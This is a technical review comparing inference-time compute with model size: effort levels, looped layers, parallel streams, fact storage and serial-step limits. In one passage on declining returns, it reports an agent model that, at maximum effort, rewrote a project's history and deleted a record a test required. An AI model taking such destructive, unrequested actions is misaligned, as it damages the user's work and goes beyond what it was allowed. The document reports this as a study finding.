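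Artificial Analysis' *How GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna compare on intelligence vs cost* (2026) found that, for every effort level of Terra, the middle model, some level of Luna or Sol either scored higher at no extra cost or matched its score for less. The comparison predates the price cuts and measures cost in dollars rather than FLOPs.

DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and V4-Flash has 13 billion, a ratio of 3.8. DeepSeek trained both on almost the same amount of text. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that Flash reaches results comparable to Pro's on reasoning tasks when it has a larger thinking budget, but remains weaker on knowledge and on the hardest agent tasks.

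The report's summary does not give the size of that budget, but tests by Artificial Analysis give some indication. Dataconomy's *DeepSeek V4 Pro (Reasoning, High Effort)* (2026) reports that Pro at high effort generated 100 million tokens on Artificial Analysis's general index. Artificial Analysis reports about 234 million for the original Flash. If the same ratio holds on reasoning tasks where the two models score equally, Flash uses 2.3 times as many tokens as Pro but only 0.62 times as many FLOPs.

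The advantage is smaller for very long texts. At one million tokens, Pro needs 27% as much compute per token as DeepSeek's previous model and Flash needs 10%, a ratio of only 2.7. The exchange rate would then be 0.87. Both figures are illustrations more than measurements, because the two token counts come from reports three months apart and may cover different sets of tests.

Larger models do not always solve problems with shorter reasoning. Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, tested models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on arithmetic and algorithmic problems of increasing size. Output length grew with problem size but did not depend systematically on model size. A model with a tenth of another's parameters would therefore need about a tenth of the compute on problems that both can solve reliably.

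The exchange rate depends heavily on how hard the problems are. Each model's probability of success falls roughly as e^(−n/m), where n is the problem's size and m grows with model size, but less than proportionally. If a smaller model has half the m of a larger one, its probability of success is the square of the larger model's. When the larger model succeeds 90% of the time, the smaller one succeeds 81% of the time. When the larger model succeeds 10% of the time, the smaller one succeeds 1% of the time and would need about ten times as many attempts.

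### When longer reasoning stops helping

The returns to longer reasoning shrink within a single model. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives scores on its general index for five effort levels of an OpenAI model released in September 2026:

| Effort | Score | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 10.3 million |
| Medium | 52 | 18.2 million |
| High | 55 | 25.6 million |
| Xhigh | 55 | 32.3 million |
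| Max | 57 | 54.3 million |

The score rises by 11 points per doubling of tokens from low to medium effort, 6 from medium to high, and only 2 from high to max. A smaller model with the same curve, but two points lower, could catch up with about 13% more tokens at the low end but would need twice as many at the high end. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0420* gives V4-Flash the same score, 24, at high and max effort on a later version of the index, so raising effort from high to max there would not make up for even a small loss of size.

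Longer reasoning can also lower accuracy. *CaveBench* (2026), which tests whether models can work out the physics of an apparatus from images, compared low and high reasoning effort on 200 six-step questions. Sol's share of fully correct answers rose from 59.5% to 74.0%, while that of Google's Gemini fell from 15.5% to 8.0%. The effect also varied by task, with Sol improving from 40% to 100% on driven pendulums but dropping from 70% to 50% on stress patterns in transparent materials. These last two figures come from only ten episodes each. A possible explanation is that longer reasoning draws in more details of the image, and the model builds on the ones it has misread.

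Sun and colleagues found several cases in which scores fell at the top of the effort range. Moonshot's Kimi K3 fell from 80.9% at high effort to 73.0% at max on Terminal-Bench, and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, fell from 54.5% to 43.2% on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) also tested Kimi K3 at several effort levels and found that more reasoning did not always raise its success rate. *Effort is not a difficulty setting* (Saxton, 2026) quotes Anthropic's advice that too much effort "can degrade answer quality".

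Many of these declines could be due to chance. Sun and colleagues ran each agent task only once per effort level, and the margins of error overlap. When they analysed the four runs per task on DeepSWE, models still failed some tasks at higher effort that they had solved at lower effort, but at rates comparable to chance. The evidence that higher effort does harm is stronger where the runs show how it happened. On one task, GLM-5.2 passed at lower effort, but at maximum effort it did more checking and also rewrote the project's history and deleted a record that the test required.

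If longer reasoning lowers the score while extra parameters still raise it at the same compute, the elasticity σ becomes negative. The equal-performance curve then slopes upwards, so a model that reasons longer needs more parameters to keep the same score. A user who can choose the effort level would avoid this region by choosing a lower one. The best score available within a compute budget would then stay flat as the budget grows, and σ would be zero.

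Lowering effort can increase compute, however. On agent tasks that Luna could solve at every setting, turning reasoning off raised the average number of model calls from 5.4 at low effort to 21.5, and the cost by a factor of 4.6. Without a chain of thought, the model took many more steps and had to process the record of its earlier steps at each one.

Any fixed effort level also wastes compute on easy questions. Sun and colleagues calculated the effect of starting at the lowest reasoning level and retrying at the highest only after a failure. For every model and benchmark, this strategy solved at least as many tasks as always using the highest level. The median saving was 25% on AIME and 42% on GPQA Diamond. However, the strategy needs a reliable way to check the first answer.

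## Reusing layers and running parallel streams inside the network

A longer chain of thought adds compute by adding tokens. A network can also do more computation on each token by sending it through the same layers several times or by processing several variants of the text in parallel. With these designs, the exchange rate can be measured more directly than in the earlier comparisons, because compute grows while the number of parameters stays the same or falls, and no verifier complicates the result. In one series of experiments, a model with 410 million parameters that runs its middle layers four times performs as well as an ordinary model with 580 million parameters, but uses as much compute as an ordinary model with one billion.

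### How a looped model works

An ordinary language model passes each token through a stack of layers once, and every layer has its own parameters. A looped model usually has three parts:

1. The prelude, a few layers at the start, turns the token into a list of numbers called the state.
2. The repeated block, a second group of layers, updates the state. The model runs this block r times with the same parameters, and each loop starts from the state that the previous one produced.
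3. The coda, a few layers at the end, turns the final state into a probability for every possible next token.

Most designs also feed the prelude's output back in at the start of every loop. When Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) left this out in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, the model failed to learn. Its loss stayed at 7.40, compared with 2.79 for the standard version.

Let N_once be the number of parameters in the prelude and coda, and N_rec the number in the repeated block. The model has N_once + N_rec parameters, but it uses about 2(N_once + r · N_rec) FLOPs per token. Its effective parameter count, N_eff, is the size of an ordinary model that reaches the same loss after training on the same number of tokens. That ordinary model uses 2N_eff FLOPs per token, so the exchange rate is

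(N_once + r · N_rec) / N_eff

for a cut in parameters by a factor of N_eff / (N_once + N_rec).

### What one loop is worth

Schwethelm and colleagues trained 116 models with one, two, four or eight loops, using between 4.6 × 10¹⁷ and 2.15 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs for each. In every model, a token passes through 20 layers in total. The looped models have two layers each in the prelude and coda, which leaves 16/r layers for the repeated block. More loops therefore mean fewer parameters at almost the same compute. (The small extra layer that feeds in the prelude's output adds 2% to 7%.)

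They then fitted the Chinchilla law to all the runs together, with the following expression in place of N:

N_eff = N_once + r^φ · N_rec

The exponent φ measures how much a repeated layer contributes compared with a new one: a block that runs r times is worth r^φ different blocks. If φ were 0, the extra loops would be wasted compute. If φ were 1, a looped model would perform as well as an ordinary one with the same compute. The best fit is φ = 0.46, with a 95% interval of 0.41 to 0.53, so a block that runs four times is worth 4^0.46, or 1.89, different blocks.

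The table applies this law to an ordinary model with a billion parameters and to looped models of the same width and total depth:

| Loops | Layers in the repeated block | Parameters | Equivalent ordinary model | Cut in parameters | Exchange rate (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 610 million | 750 million | 1.2 times | 1.3 |
| 4 | 4 | 410 million | 580 million | 1.4 times | 1.7 |
| 8 | 2 | 310 million | 460 million | 1.5 times | 2.2 |

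Going from four loops to eight raises the exchange rate from 1.7 to 2.2, but the parameter reduction that looping can offset grows only from 1.4-fold to 1.5-fold. The equal-performance curve bends the same way for the other mechanisms. Unlike repeated sampling or tree search, looping also increases training compute, because the backward pass has to go through every loop too. The 410-million-parameter model takes 1.7 times as much compute to train as the 580-million-parameter model it matches.

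The estimate of φ is fairly stable within this set-up. Adding models with total depths of 18 and 24 layers gave 0.47. Schwethelm and colleagues also trained a pair of models with about 20 times the largest budget in the main experiment. The loss of the model with four loops was 0.061 higher than that of the ordinary one, within the range of 0.05 to 0.08 for the smaller pairs.

### How training and design change φ

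φ describes a particular way of building and training looped models, and two changes moved it in opposite directions.

The first change was truncated backpropagation, a common way to save compute by running the backward pass through only the last loops. Schwethelm and colleagues used the last half. This cut training compute per token by about 30%, so the models could train on about 1.3 times as many tokens for the same budget. Loss improved, but φ fell from 0.45 (the value for the four smaller budgets used in this test) to 0.38. The early loops still run, but the backward pass no longer computes how they should change, so they probably learn to do less useful work. The lower loss came from the extra training data and from the larger models that are optimal under this method.

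The second change, called hyperconnections, raised φ to 0.65. The model kept two versions of the state it passed between loops, rather than one, and learned how to mix them at each step. It can then keep information from earlier loops that later loops might otherwise overwrite. With four loops, the 410-million-parameter model would be worth about 690 million parameters at φ = 0.65, compared with 540 million at φ = 0.38.

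The 0.65 figure may be too high, because the ordinary models in the comparison did not get hyperconnections, which might have improved them too. *ARLoop* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by testing a related design, which lets each layer select which earlier results to read, in both looped and unlooped models. It measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. At 140 million parameters, the design lowered perplexity by 0.11 in a model that ran its layers once and by 0.53 in one that ran them three times, so better connections between loops do make looping more valuable.

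Truncation is less attractive when developers can also choose the number of loops. In *Truncate or Not?*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied the number of loops in the forward and backward passes separately across almost 600 training runs. At equal training compute, a model with fewer loops and a full backward pass consistently did better than one with more loops and a truncated backward pass.

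### Whether the gain has a ceiling

Under a power law, enough loops could replace any number of parameters. Schwethelm and colleagues treat theirs only as an approximation for the range they tested. Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, at Meta, proposed a formula that levels off:

N_eff = N + κ₁ · N_rec · (1 − e^(−(r−1)/κ₂))

Here N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token without looping. κ₁ is the largest possible gain, as a multiple of the block's size, and κ₂ determines how many loops it takes to approach that gain. They fitted this formula and two others to models with up to eight loops, then used each to predict the loss of models with 16. The typical error was 0.009 for the bounded formula, 0.031 for the power law, and 0.257 for a linear formula that counts every loop as a new block.

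This is good evidence that the gain from looping flattens more quickly than a power law. The results of Yao and colleagues also support this. They trained separate 370-million-parameter models with one, two, three and four loops, which reached perplexities of 13.32, 12.55, 12.17 and 11.99, so each improvement was about half the one before.

The height of the ceiling is much less certain. In the Meta fit, κ₁ is 0.37 and κ₂ is 1.40 for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. No number of loops could then make a block worth more than 1.37 blocks, and four loops already make it worth 1.32. Xiong and colleagues also fitted a bounded law, in which r fully trained loops make a block worth

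e^(1.11 · (1 − r^(−1.26)))

different blocks. This gives 1.91 for two loops, 2.50 for four, and 3.04 as the upper limit. The two bounded laws disagree with each other more than either needs to disagree with the power law at four loops, where the power law gives 1.89.

Depth may explain part of the disagreement. Xiong and colleagues added loops to networks with only 8 to 16 layers, which may benefit a lot from more depth. Schwethelm and colleagues kept the total depth at 20 layers. The Meta models had 20 to 32 layers before any looping, including 16 to 28 in the repeated block, so they may have gained little from more depth. The studies also differ in training data and in the formula that relates parameters to loss, so the differences in N_eff may not come from looping alone.

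Xiong and colleagues directly compared a two-loop model of 344 million parameters with an ordinary model of 471 million, not counting the parameters that represent the vocabulary. Both were close to the best size for their training budgets. The looped model had a slightly lower loss (2.36 compared with 2.37) and took 8% more training compute. About half its parameters are in the repeated block, so it uses roughly 10% more compute per token than the ordinary model. The exchange rate is therefore about 1.1 times the compute per token for a 1.4-fold cut in parameters, considerably better than the rates implied by φ = 0.46.

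Mixtures of experts gain more from looping than dense models do. A dense block uses the same parameters in every loop, but a mixture of experts has a router, a small network that can send a token to different groups of parameters, called experts, each time. In trained models with eight times as many experts as they use at once, Chen and colleagues at Meta found that a token reached 1.7 times as many different experts over eight loops as in a single pass.

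In this law, both κ₁ and κ₂ grow as m^(−0.33), where m is the share of parameters that are active. If an eighth of them are active rather than all, the ceiling on the gain rises from 0.37 to 0.73 times the active parameters in the block, and the model takes about twice as many loops to approach it. Part of this gain comes from parameters that a single pass would have left unused, so the gain is not purely a substitution of compute for parameters.

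### Adding loops after training

The laws above compare models trained with a fixed number of loops. A user can also run a looped model's block more times than in training, which is closer to letting a reasoning model think for longer. This usually brings little or no gain.

Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, trained looped models with a different random number of loops for each text, so that the models would learn to work with various numbers. The average number, μ, ranged from 2 to 12. They then ran the models with up to 24 loops. In each case, the loss levelled off near the average used in training, following the curve

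L(T) = L_floor + Z · e^(−zT/μ)

where T is the number of loops in use, and Z and z are fitted constants. The curve approaches L_floor, which depends on the training data and on the number of loops in training. Running more loops afterwards brings the loss closer to this floor but cannot lower the floor itself.

A 140-million-parameter model trained with an average of eight loops had a loss of 3.28 when run with one loop, 2.97 with four and 2.95 with eight. An ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same data, had a loss of 3.07, so the looped model was worse than the ordinary one when it ran its block only once. Removing loops from a trained model can raise its loss much more than the effective parameter counts suggest, because those counts compare models that were each trained for the number of loops they run.

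Prairie and colleagues' law for the floor counts every loop as a full set of new parameters, the form that predicted worst in the Meta comparison. It still predicted the losses of new models to within about 1%. They fitted it with the number of parameters held fixed, though, so the other constants could compensate for overvalued loops. The law is useful for dividing a training budget between loops and data, but it does not measure how many parameters a loop replaces.

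Experiments with other kinds of looped model gave similar results. *dLoop* (2026) describes a language model trained with up to three extra loops. Its accuracy on the school maths problems of GSM8K was 79.2% with two extra loops and 78.2% with three. With four and five, which it had never used in training, accuracy stayed about the same, at 78.1% and 78.4%.

*UpLoop* (2026) added loops to an existing ordinary model during further training. A fourth loop helped only slightly, whether or not the model had been trained with it. A version trained with three loops improved its average score from 58.07 to 58.55 when it ran a fourth, close to the 58.70 of a version trained with four.

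Extra loops can help more on problems that are solved by repeating a clear procedure. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) studies a looped block that must find which points in a graph are connected. After training, the block could solve harder cases than it had trained on by running for longer, but only within a limited range of loop counts. According to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), other looped models have performed best at an intermediate number of loops, after which their performance collapsed.

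Developers can make the number of loops adjustable within the trained range. Chen and colleagues at Meta trained a looped mixture of experts to predict the next token after each of its five loops, so it could stop after any of them. Its average score on 14 benchmarks was 36.6 with one loop, 43.0 with two, 46.0 with three, 46.7 with four and 46.9 with five. The second loop added 6.4 points and the fifth only 0.2, so the exchange rate rises very steeply towards the end of the trained range.

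### Parallel streams

A network can also do more work on a token without making the computation any deeper. ParScale, which Chen, Hui and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Parallel Scaling Law for Language Models*, runs the same text through one network several times in parallel:

1. It makes P copies of the text and puts a different learned prefix in front of each one. The prefixes make the network process each copy slightly differently.
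2. It runs all the copies through the same layers.
3. A small additional network gives each copy's output a weight, and the weighted average becomes the prediction for the next token.

The prefixes and the weighting network add only about 0.2% to the parameter count for each stream. *BatchParScale* (2026) notes that the streams do not interact until their outputs are combined at the end. The combined output is a single prediction for each token, so the model produces one answer rather than several to choose from.

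Chen and colleagues at Alibaba trained models with 0.5 to 4.4 billion parameters and one, two, four or eight streams, all on 42 billion tokens. Each doubling of the number of streams reduced the loss by a similar amount, which led them to the law

N_eff = N · (1 + k · ln P)

The constant k was 0.39 for models trained on Python code and 0.33 for models trained on the Pile, a collection of general text. Since ln 8 is 2.08, eight streams have the same effect as multiplying the parameters by 1 + 0.39 × 2.08 = 1.81 on code and by 1.69 on general text. Eight streams take about eight times the compute, so the exchange rates are 8/1.81 = 4.4 for a 1.8-fold cut in parameters and 8/1.69 = 4.7 for a 1.7-fold cut. Both are well above the rates for looped models.

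The gain is small because the streams make similar mistakes. Averaging several predictions cancels errors only where the errors differ. Suppose that ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two streams, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. Chen and colleagues at Alibaba derived the following for streams with equal weights:

excess loss with P streams = excess loss with one stream × (1 + (P − 1)ρ) / P

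The excess loss is the loss above the minimum that an ideal predictor would reach. If ρ is 1, the fraction equals 1 and the extra streams don't reduce the loss. If ρ is 0, eight streams cut the excess loss to an eighth.

The measured gains imply a high correlation. If the excess loss falls with model size as in the corrected Chinchilla law, the results on code correspond to a ρ of about 0.84 with two streams and 0.79 with eight. If ρ stayed at 0.8 as more streams were added, the excess loss could never fall below 80% of its original value, and the streams could never be worth more than 1.9 times the parameters. For the logarithmic law to continue, the correlation has to keep falling as the number of streams grows. Chen and colleagues at Alibaba tested no more than eight streams and leave open whether there is a ceiling beyond that. The method of varying the input made little difference in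 their early experiments, so better prefixes may not lower the correlation much.

Streams are easier than loops to add to a finished model, although they need some training. Chen and colleagues at Alibaba trained a 1.8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, then introduced the streams for a final 20 billion. The loss was higher at first because the new parameters started at random values, but the model adapted after about 200 million tokens. With eight streams, it solved 38.4% of GSM8K problems, compared with 28.7% for a one-stream model trained on the same data. In another experiment, they trained only the prefixes and the weighting network and left the rest of an existing model unchanged. Code generation still improved, so one network can run with more or fewer streams as needed.

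### The gains side by side

The table gives the factor by which each law multiplies the parameters that the network uses repeatedly. Those are the parameters of the repeated block in a looped model, and all of them in a model with parallel streams:

| Loops or streams | Loops, power law (φ = 0.46) | Loops, bounded law from Meta (dense) | Loops, bounded law from Xiong and colleagues | Streams, code | Streams, general text |
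|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.38 | 1.19 | 1.91 | 1.27 | 1.23 |
| 4 | 1.89 | 1.32 | 2.50 | 1.54 | 1.46 |
| 8 | 2.60 | 1.37 | 2.80 | 1.81 | 1.69 |
| No limit | unlimited | 1.37 | 3.04 | unlimited | unlimited |

In every column, the compute for these parameters grows in proportion to the number in the first column, so all the laws have diminishing returns. A whole looped model gains less than the table shows because its prelude and coda run only once. If half the parameters are in the repeated block, four loops at φ = 0.46 are equivalent to having 1.45 times the parameters but take 2.5 times the compute.

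Two of the three laws for loops give higher values than the law for streams, probably because each loop can build on the result of the previous one, while all the streams start from the same text and do much the same work. The third, the Meta law, gives lower values than the law for streams in every row, so the ranking of loops and streams depends on which measurement of looping is right.

### Next-token loss and success at tasks

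All the laws in the table come from next-token loss, but models with equal loss can perform differently on tasks. On Core, a collection of standard benchmarks, the 770-million-parameter looped model from Prairie and colleagues scored 25.1, almost the same as an ordinary model with 1.3 billion parameters (25.5). But its perplexity of 12.49 was only about halfway between those of the ordinary models with 770 million (13.08) and 1.3 billion parameters (11.95). The looped model runs the middle third of its layers eight times, so it uses roughly twice as much compute per token as the 1.3-billion-parameter model. On Core, that extra compute makes up for a 1.7-fold cut in parameters, but measured by loss it makes up for a considerably smaller cut.

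ParScale shows a similar difference on code. A 1.6-billion-parameter model with eight streams scored 39.1% on programming tasks, almost the same as the 39.2% scored by an ordinary 4.4-billion-parameter model. The streams therefore made up for a 2.8-fold cut in parameters, an exchange rate of 2.9, whereas the law predicts a 1.8-fold cut and a rate of 4.4. This estimate depends heavily on the eight-stream score, because the small model gained only 0.2 points from two streams to four and then 1.5 points from four to eight. On general tasks, the small model with eight streams scored slightly higher than an ordinary 2.8-billion-parameter model, which is close to the size the law predicts it would match.

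The gap between loss and task scores probably exists because extra computation helps more with reasoning than with recalling facts. Meta's looped mixture of experts had about half the parameters of an ordinary one trained with the same compute. With four loops and 1.5 times as much compute per token, it matched the larger model's average on two reasoning benchmarks. Across all 14 benchmarks, it was still 3.3 points behind with five loops. This comparison somewhat understates the value of looping, because the looped model had trained on half as many tokens.

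Schwethelm and colleagues also tried to measure φ for particular kinds of task, using the loss on the correct answers. They got 0.58 for factual questions and 0.71 for questions about a given passage, both higher than the 0.46 for ordinary text. They could not estimate φ for maths word problems and simple reasoning puzzles, because the differences between looped and ordinary models were no larger than the differences between repeated training runs. Looping would be expected to help most with reasoning, but their models were probably too small to do these tasks well.

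## What neither side can buy: stored facts and serial steps

The exchange rate varies by task partly because parameters store facts about the world, while inference-time compute carries out steps in order. Reasoning cannot recover a fact that training never stored in the parameters, and some problems take more steps than one pass through the network can perform.

### A date and a multiplication

Suppose a small model is asked when an obscure museum opened, but retained no trace of the answer from training. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates that a founding year has about 500 plausible values, or 9 bits of information. If the model guesses evenly among them, about 350 samples give a 50% chance that at least one is correct. But the samples don't show which one, and a verifier could identify it only with information about the date. Longer reasoning could narrow the range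 if the model knew, for example, when the museum's founder died, but that is also a stored fact. Without such clues or an outside check, the exchange rate for this question is infinite.

By contrast, multiplying two 20-digit numbers by the school method takes 400 single-digit products and a similar number of additions. The model has to store only the multiplication table and the rules for carrying, and it can write out the working in several thousand tokens. Doubling the number of digits quadruples the work but requires no new knowledge. The model would have to store the products of about 10⁴⁰ pairs of numbers to answer from memory instead.

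### How many facts fit in a parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured storage capacity with invented biographies because they could calculate exactly how much information these contained. Each person had a random birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. A birth date was one of 67,200 possibilities, so it held log₂ 67,200, or about 16 bits. They then used a trained model's accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits the model must have stored.

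Models that had seen each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter, whatever their depth or width. A birth date takes up about eight parameters. At this rate, a 7-billion-parameter model can hold 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined.

Models trained on ordinary text probably store less. Capacity fell to 1 bit per parameter when models saw each fact only 100 times. With the same 100 exposures, models stored one-twentieth as much useful knowledge when seven eighths of the training text was useless filler as they did without the filler. Marking the useful text with a special token raised this to half as much.

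Later estimates differ by a factor of almost five. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained small models on random sequences of tokens and measured how much each model helped compress them. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026), Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues searched for the smallest one-layer model that could learn a set of random facts perfectly. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gives a lower figure from experiments with random labels.

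| Study | Material | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, 1,000 exposures | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, 100 exposures | 1 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random sequences | 3.5 to 3.8 |
| Basareh and colleagues | 1,560 to 49,920 random facts | 2.0 to 2.2 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.8 |

Basareh and colleagues also found that the width a model needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of facts. This is consistent with a fixed number of bits per parameter because, in their set-up, every person or place has its own entry in the model's vocabulary, and these entries are parameters too. Their largest set of facts contains about 700,000 bits. The smallest model that learned it has 4,617 parameters in its layer and about 316,000 in its vocabulary table, so it stores 2.2 bits per parameter overall.

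Some theoretical constructions store N facts in only about √N parameters, but they are still subject to the limit on information. If the facts are random, each parameter has to hold more bits when there are fewer of them, and a parameter stored as a 16-bit number can hold at most 16 bits.

How much a mixture-of-experts model can recall depends on its total parameter count. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models with 32 experts had only 1.3 times less capacity than ordinary models of the same total size, while using just 8.8% of their parameters for each token. Compute per token depends on the active parameters, so one value of N cannot describe both recall capacity and compute.

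### Recall in released models

Li tested released models on 1,400 factual questions, divided into seven levels of obscurity. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added 15.9 percentage points to the score, and size alone accounted for 91% of the variation.

Longer reasoning helped much less. Li compared 30 models with and without a thinking mode, and thinking added 2.3 points on average. By the size trend, that equals the gain from 1.4 times as many parameters (10^(2.3/15.9)). If thinking multiplied the number of tokens by ten, a model 1.4 times smaller would use 7.2 times as much compute to catch up, which gives an elasticity σ of about 0.17.

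The effect varied widely around that average, from a loss of 11.0 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to a gain of 17.3 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Gains were largest on moderately obscure facts and vanished at the most obscure level, which suggests that reasoning helps a model retrieve facts it has stored but cannot easily recall. Even on the second most obscure level, V4-Pro rose from 16.5% to 46.4%, so a wrong immediate answer does not prove that the model lacks the fact.

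Refusals may also make the average understate how much thinking helps recall. A model that declines to answer gets no credit, and Li attributes many of the losses to greater caution in thinking mode.

Better training has not replaced size for these facts either. Among open models of equal size, scores on Li's questions rose by 0.13 points for each month later a model was released, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Scores on the science questions of GPQA Diamond rose by 2 points per month.

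### Recall and reasoning at equal compute

Looped models offer a more controlled comparison, because looping adds computation without adding room for facts. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary 24-layer model with a billion parameters on 250 billion tokens. They also trained models with 4 to 12 layers, looped so that each token passed through 24 layers. The looped models were worse than the ordinary model at predicting text and recalling facts, but they came much closer to it on reasoning tasks and sometimes did better.

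*Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers* (Frey, Shomali and colleagues, 2026) compares a 12-layer model that can run each layer up to three times with an ordinary 36-layer model. Both used the same compute and trained on 14 billion tokens. The table also includes results for a looped mixture of experts trained by Chen and colleagues at Meta, which has 1.3 billion parameters and is compared with an ordinary model that has 2.9 billion. The last column shows what share of the gap between the unlooped small model and the larger model was closed by looping.

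| Study and test | Small model, one pass | Small model, looped | Larger model | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frey, maths (bits per byte, lower is better) | 2.163 | 1.687 | 1.801 | 131% |
| Frey, common sense | 47.7% | 50.1% | 52.3% | 52% |
| Meta, GSM8K (school maths) | 10.5% | 41.5% | 42.9% | 96% |
| Meta, BBH (mixed reasoning) | 18.6% | 31.5% | 29.8% | 115% |
| Meta, TriviaQA (facts) | 18.2% | 27.1% | 39.8% | 41% |
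| Meta, Natural Questions (facts) | 5.7% | 9.8% | 13.8% | 51% |

In both studies, looping made up for the missing parameters almost completely on reasoning tests and by about half on the others. But each comparison has a weakness. Frey and colleagues used models with only about 200 million parameters and measured maths by how well the model predicts a correct answer, not how often it produces one. Common sense also depends on more than stored facts.

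Meta's looped model trained on half as many tokens as the larger one, so it probably saw each fact fewer times. Allen-Zhu and Li found that how much a model can store depends strongly on how often it sees each fact, so some of the gap in recall may come from training data rather than size. The Meta model's one-pass scores were measured by stopping a looped model early, which makes looping look more useful on every test.

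Looping still improved recall in both studies, even though extra passes store nothing new, probably because they help the model find and use what it has stored. Frey and colleagues cite earlier work in which looped models stored about as much per parameter as ordinary ones but were better at combining facts. Adding a learned memory table with about 10 million parameters to their own looped model raised common-sense accuracy from 50.1% to 51.1%, so the extra storage recovered some of the loss.

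The results of Schwethelm and colleagues only partly fit this picture. Their ordinary model was the best at factual questions at every training budget, but a loop was worth more on these questions than on ordinary text.

Parallel streams give weaker evidence. Streams were worth more on Python code than on general text, so Chen and colleagues at Alibaba conjecture that parameters mainly determine memory and computation mainly determines reasoning. However, they made only one fit for each collection of text, and the two collections differ in more than how much reasoning they require. In their largest model, eight streams added 6.2 points on programming tasks and 2.4 on general ones. But in a smaller model trained for longer, eight streams also improved the score on MMLU, which tests a lot of factual knowledge, by a relative 23%.

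### Steps that must happen in order

Parameters also have a limit. Almost all language models are transformers, networks that pass each token through a fixed number of layers. Each layer can do many calculations in parallel but only a few in sequence, and widening it adds only parallel calculations.

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) makes this limit precise. It proves that constant-depth threshold circuits can compute anything a transformer can compute in one pass. Threshold circuits are built from gates that output 1 if enough of their inputs are 1. Constant depth means that the longest path through the gates does not grow with the input, although the number of gates may grow polynomially. The proof assumes that the transformer has a fixed number of layers and that the precision of its internal numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the text length.

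Five cups each cover a different ball. Given a list of n swaps, a model must output where every ball ends up. Most complexity theorists believe, though no one has proved, that constant-depth threshold circuits cannot solve this problem for every n. If they are right, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can answer without generating intermediate steps for inputs of every length, even if its width grows polynomially with n.

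With a chain of thought, the model can write down the new arrangement after each swap and read it in the next pass. The number of steps in sequence then grows with the length of the text it writes. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal showed how much this adds:

- If the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the model gains little.
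- If it grows in proportion to the input length, the model can solve the cup problem and any other that requires tracking a fixed number of possible states.
- If it can grow polynomially, the model can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time.

The last two results assume a small change to how the network normalises its internal values. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), Zhiyuan Li and colleagues similarly proved that T written steps are enough to reproduce any circuit with T gates, even if the network's numbers have constant precision and its width grows only with the logarithm of the input length. These proofs show that suitable parameters exist, but not whether training would find them.

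Looping also lifts the limit, since Saunshi and colleagues proved that T loops can reproduce T steps of a chain of thought. Repeated sampling does not lift it if every sample is an immediate answer, because the samples are shallow calculations run in parallel, and taking a majority vote adds only one more layer of threshold gates.

### What the limit means at practical sizes

The theorems are about inputs that can grow without limit. At any one length, a large enough network can store the answer to every possible input. "No number of parameters suffices" means that, for a fixed number of layers, the required number of parameters grows faster than any polynomial in the input length.

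This matters less than it seems for the cups, because a network can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Ten rounds reduce 1,024 swaps to one overall rearrangement. If each layer completed one round, a model with 80 layers could in principle handle more swaps than any text could contain.

Other problems have no known shortcut of this kind. One example is applying a hash function, which scrambles a number irreversibly, to its own output 10,000 times. Even on the generous assumption that each layer could complete one application, a model with 80 layers would complete only 80 in one pass. Completing all 10,000 in one pass would take 125 times as many layers. Since a layer has about 12 × width² parameters, the model would need 125 times as many parameters at constant width, or about two million times as many if width grew in proportion to depth. The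 original model could instead use a chain of thought to write down the intermediate results.

Saunshi and colleagues tested the effect of depth by training small networks to add three-digit numbers without writing any intermediate steps. The table gives their accuracy on sums of 32 numbers:

| Layers | Run once | Looped to a total depth of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 99.6% |
| 2 | 38.8% | 99.5% |
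| 3 | 60.7% | 96.6% |
| 12 | 100.0% | |

A single layer run 12 times almost matches 12 different layers at the same compute. Cutting the layers' parameters 12-fold therefore has an exchange rate of about 1, much better than for looped models on ordinary text. On artificial maths problems, one layer scored 24.5% with a single pass, 52.3% with two, 69.9% with four and 73.2% with eight, the same as an ordinary eight-layer network.

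These results show that depth matters in practice, but they do not test the theorems. Constant-depth threshold circuits can add many numbers and multiply two long ones, so in theory some fixed depth is enough for the task the shallow networks failed at. Real models may therefore fail because training does not find a solution, well before they reach the limits in the theorems.

### Looking facts up

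A model with access to a search engine or a database does not have to store every fact. Li cites earlier work in which retrieval supplied facts that models could not recall about less popular subjects. Retrieval makes up for missing knowledge but uses more compute, because the model has to read what it finds.

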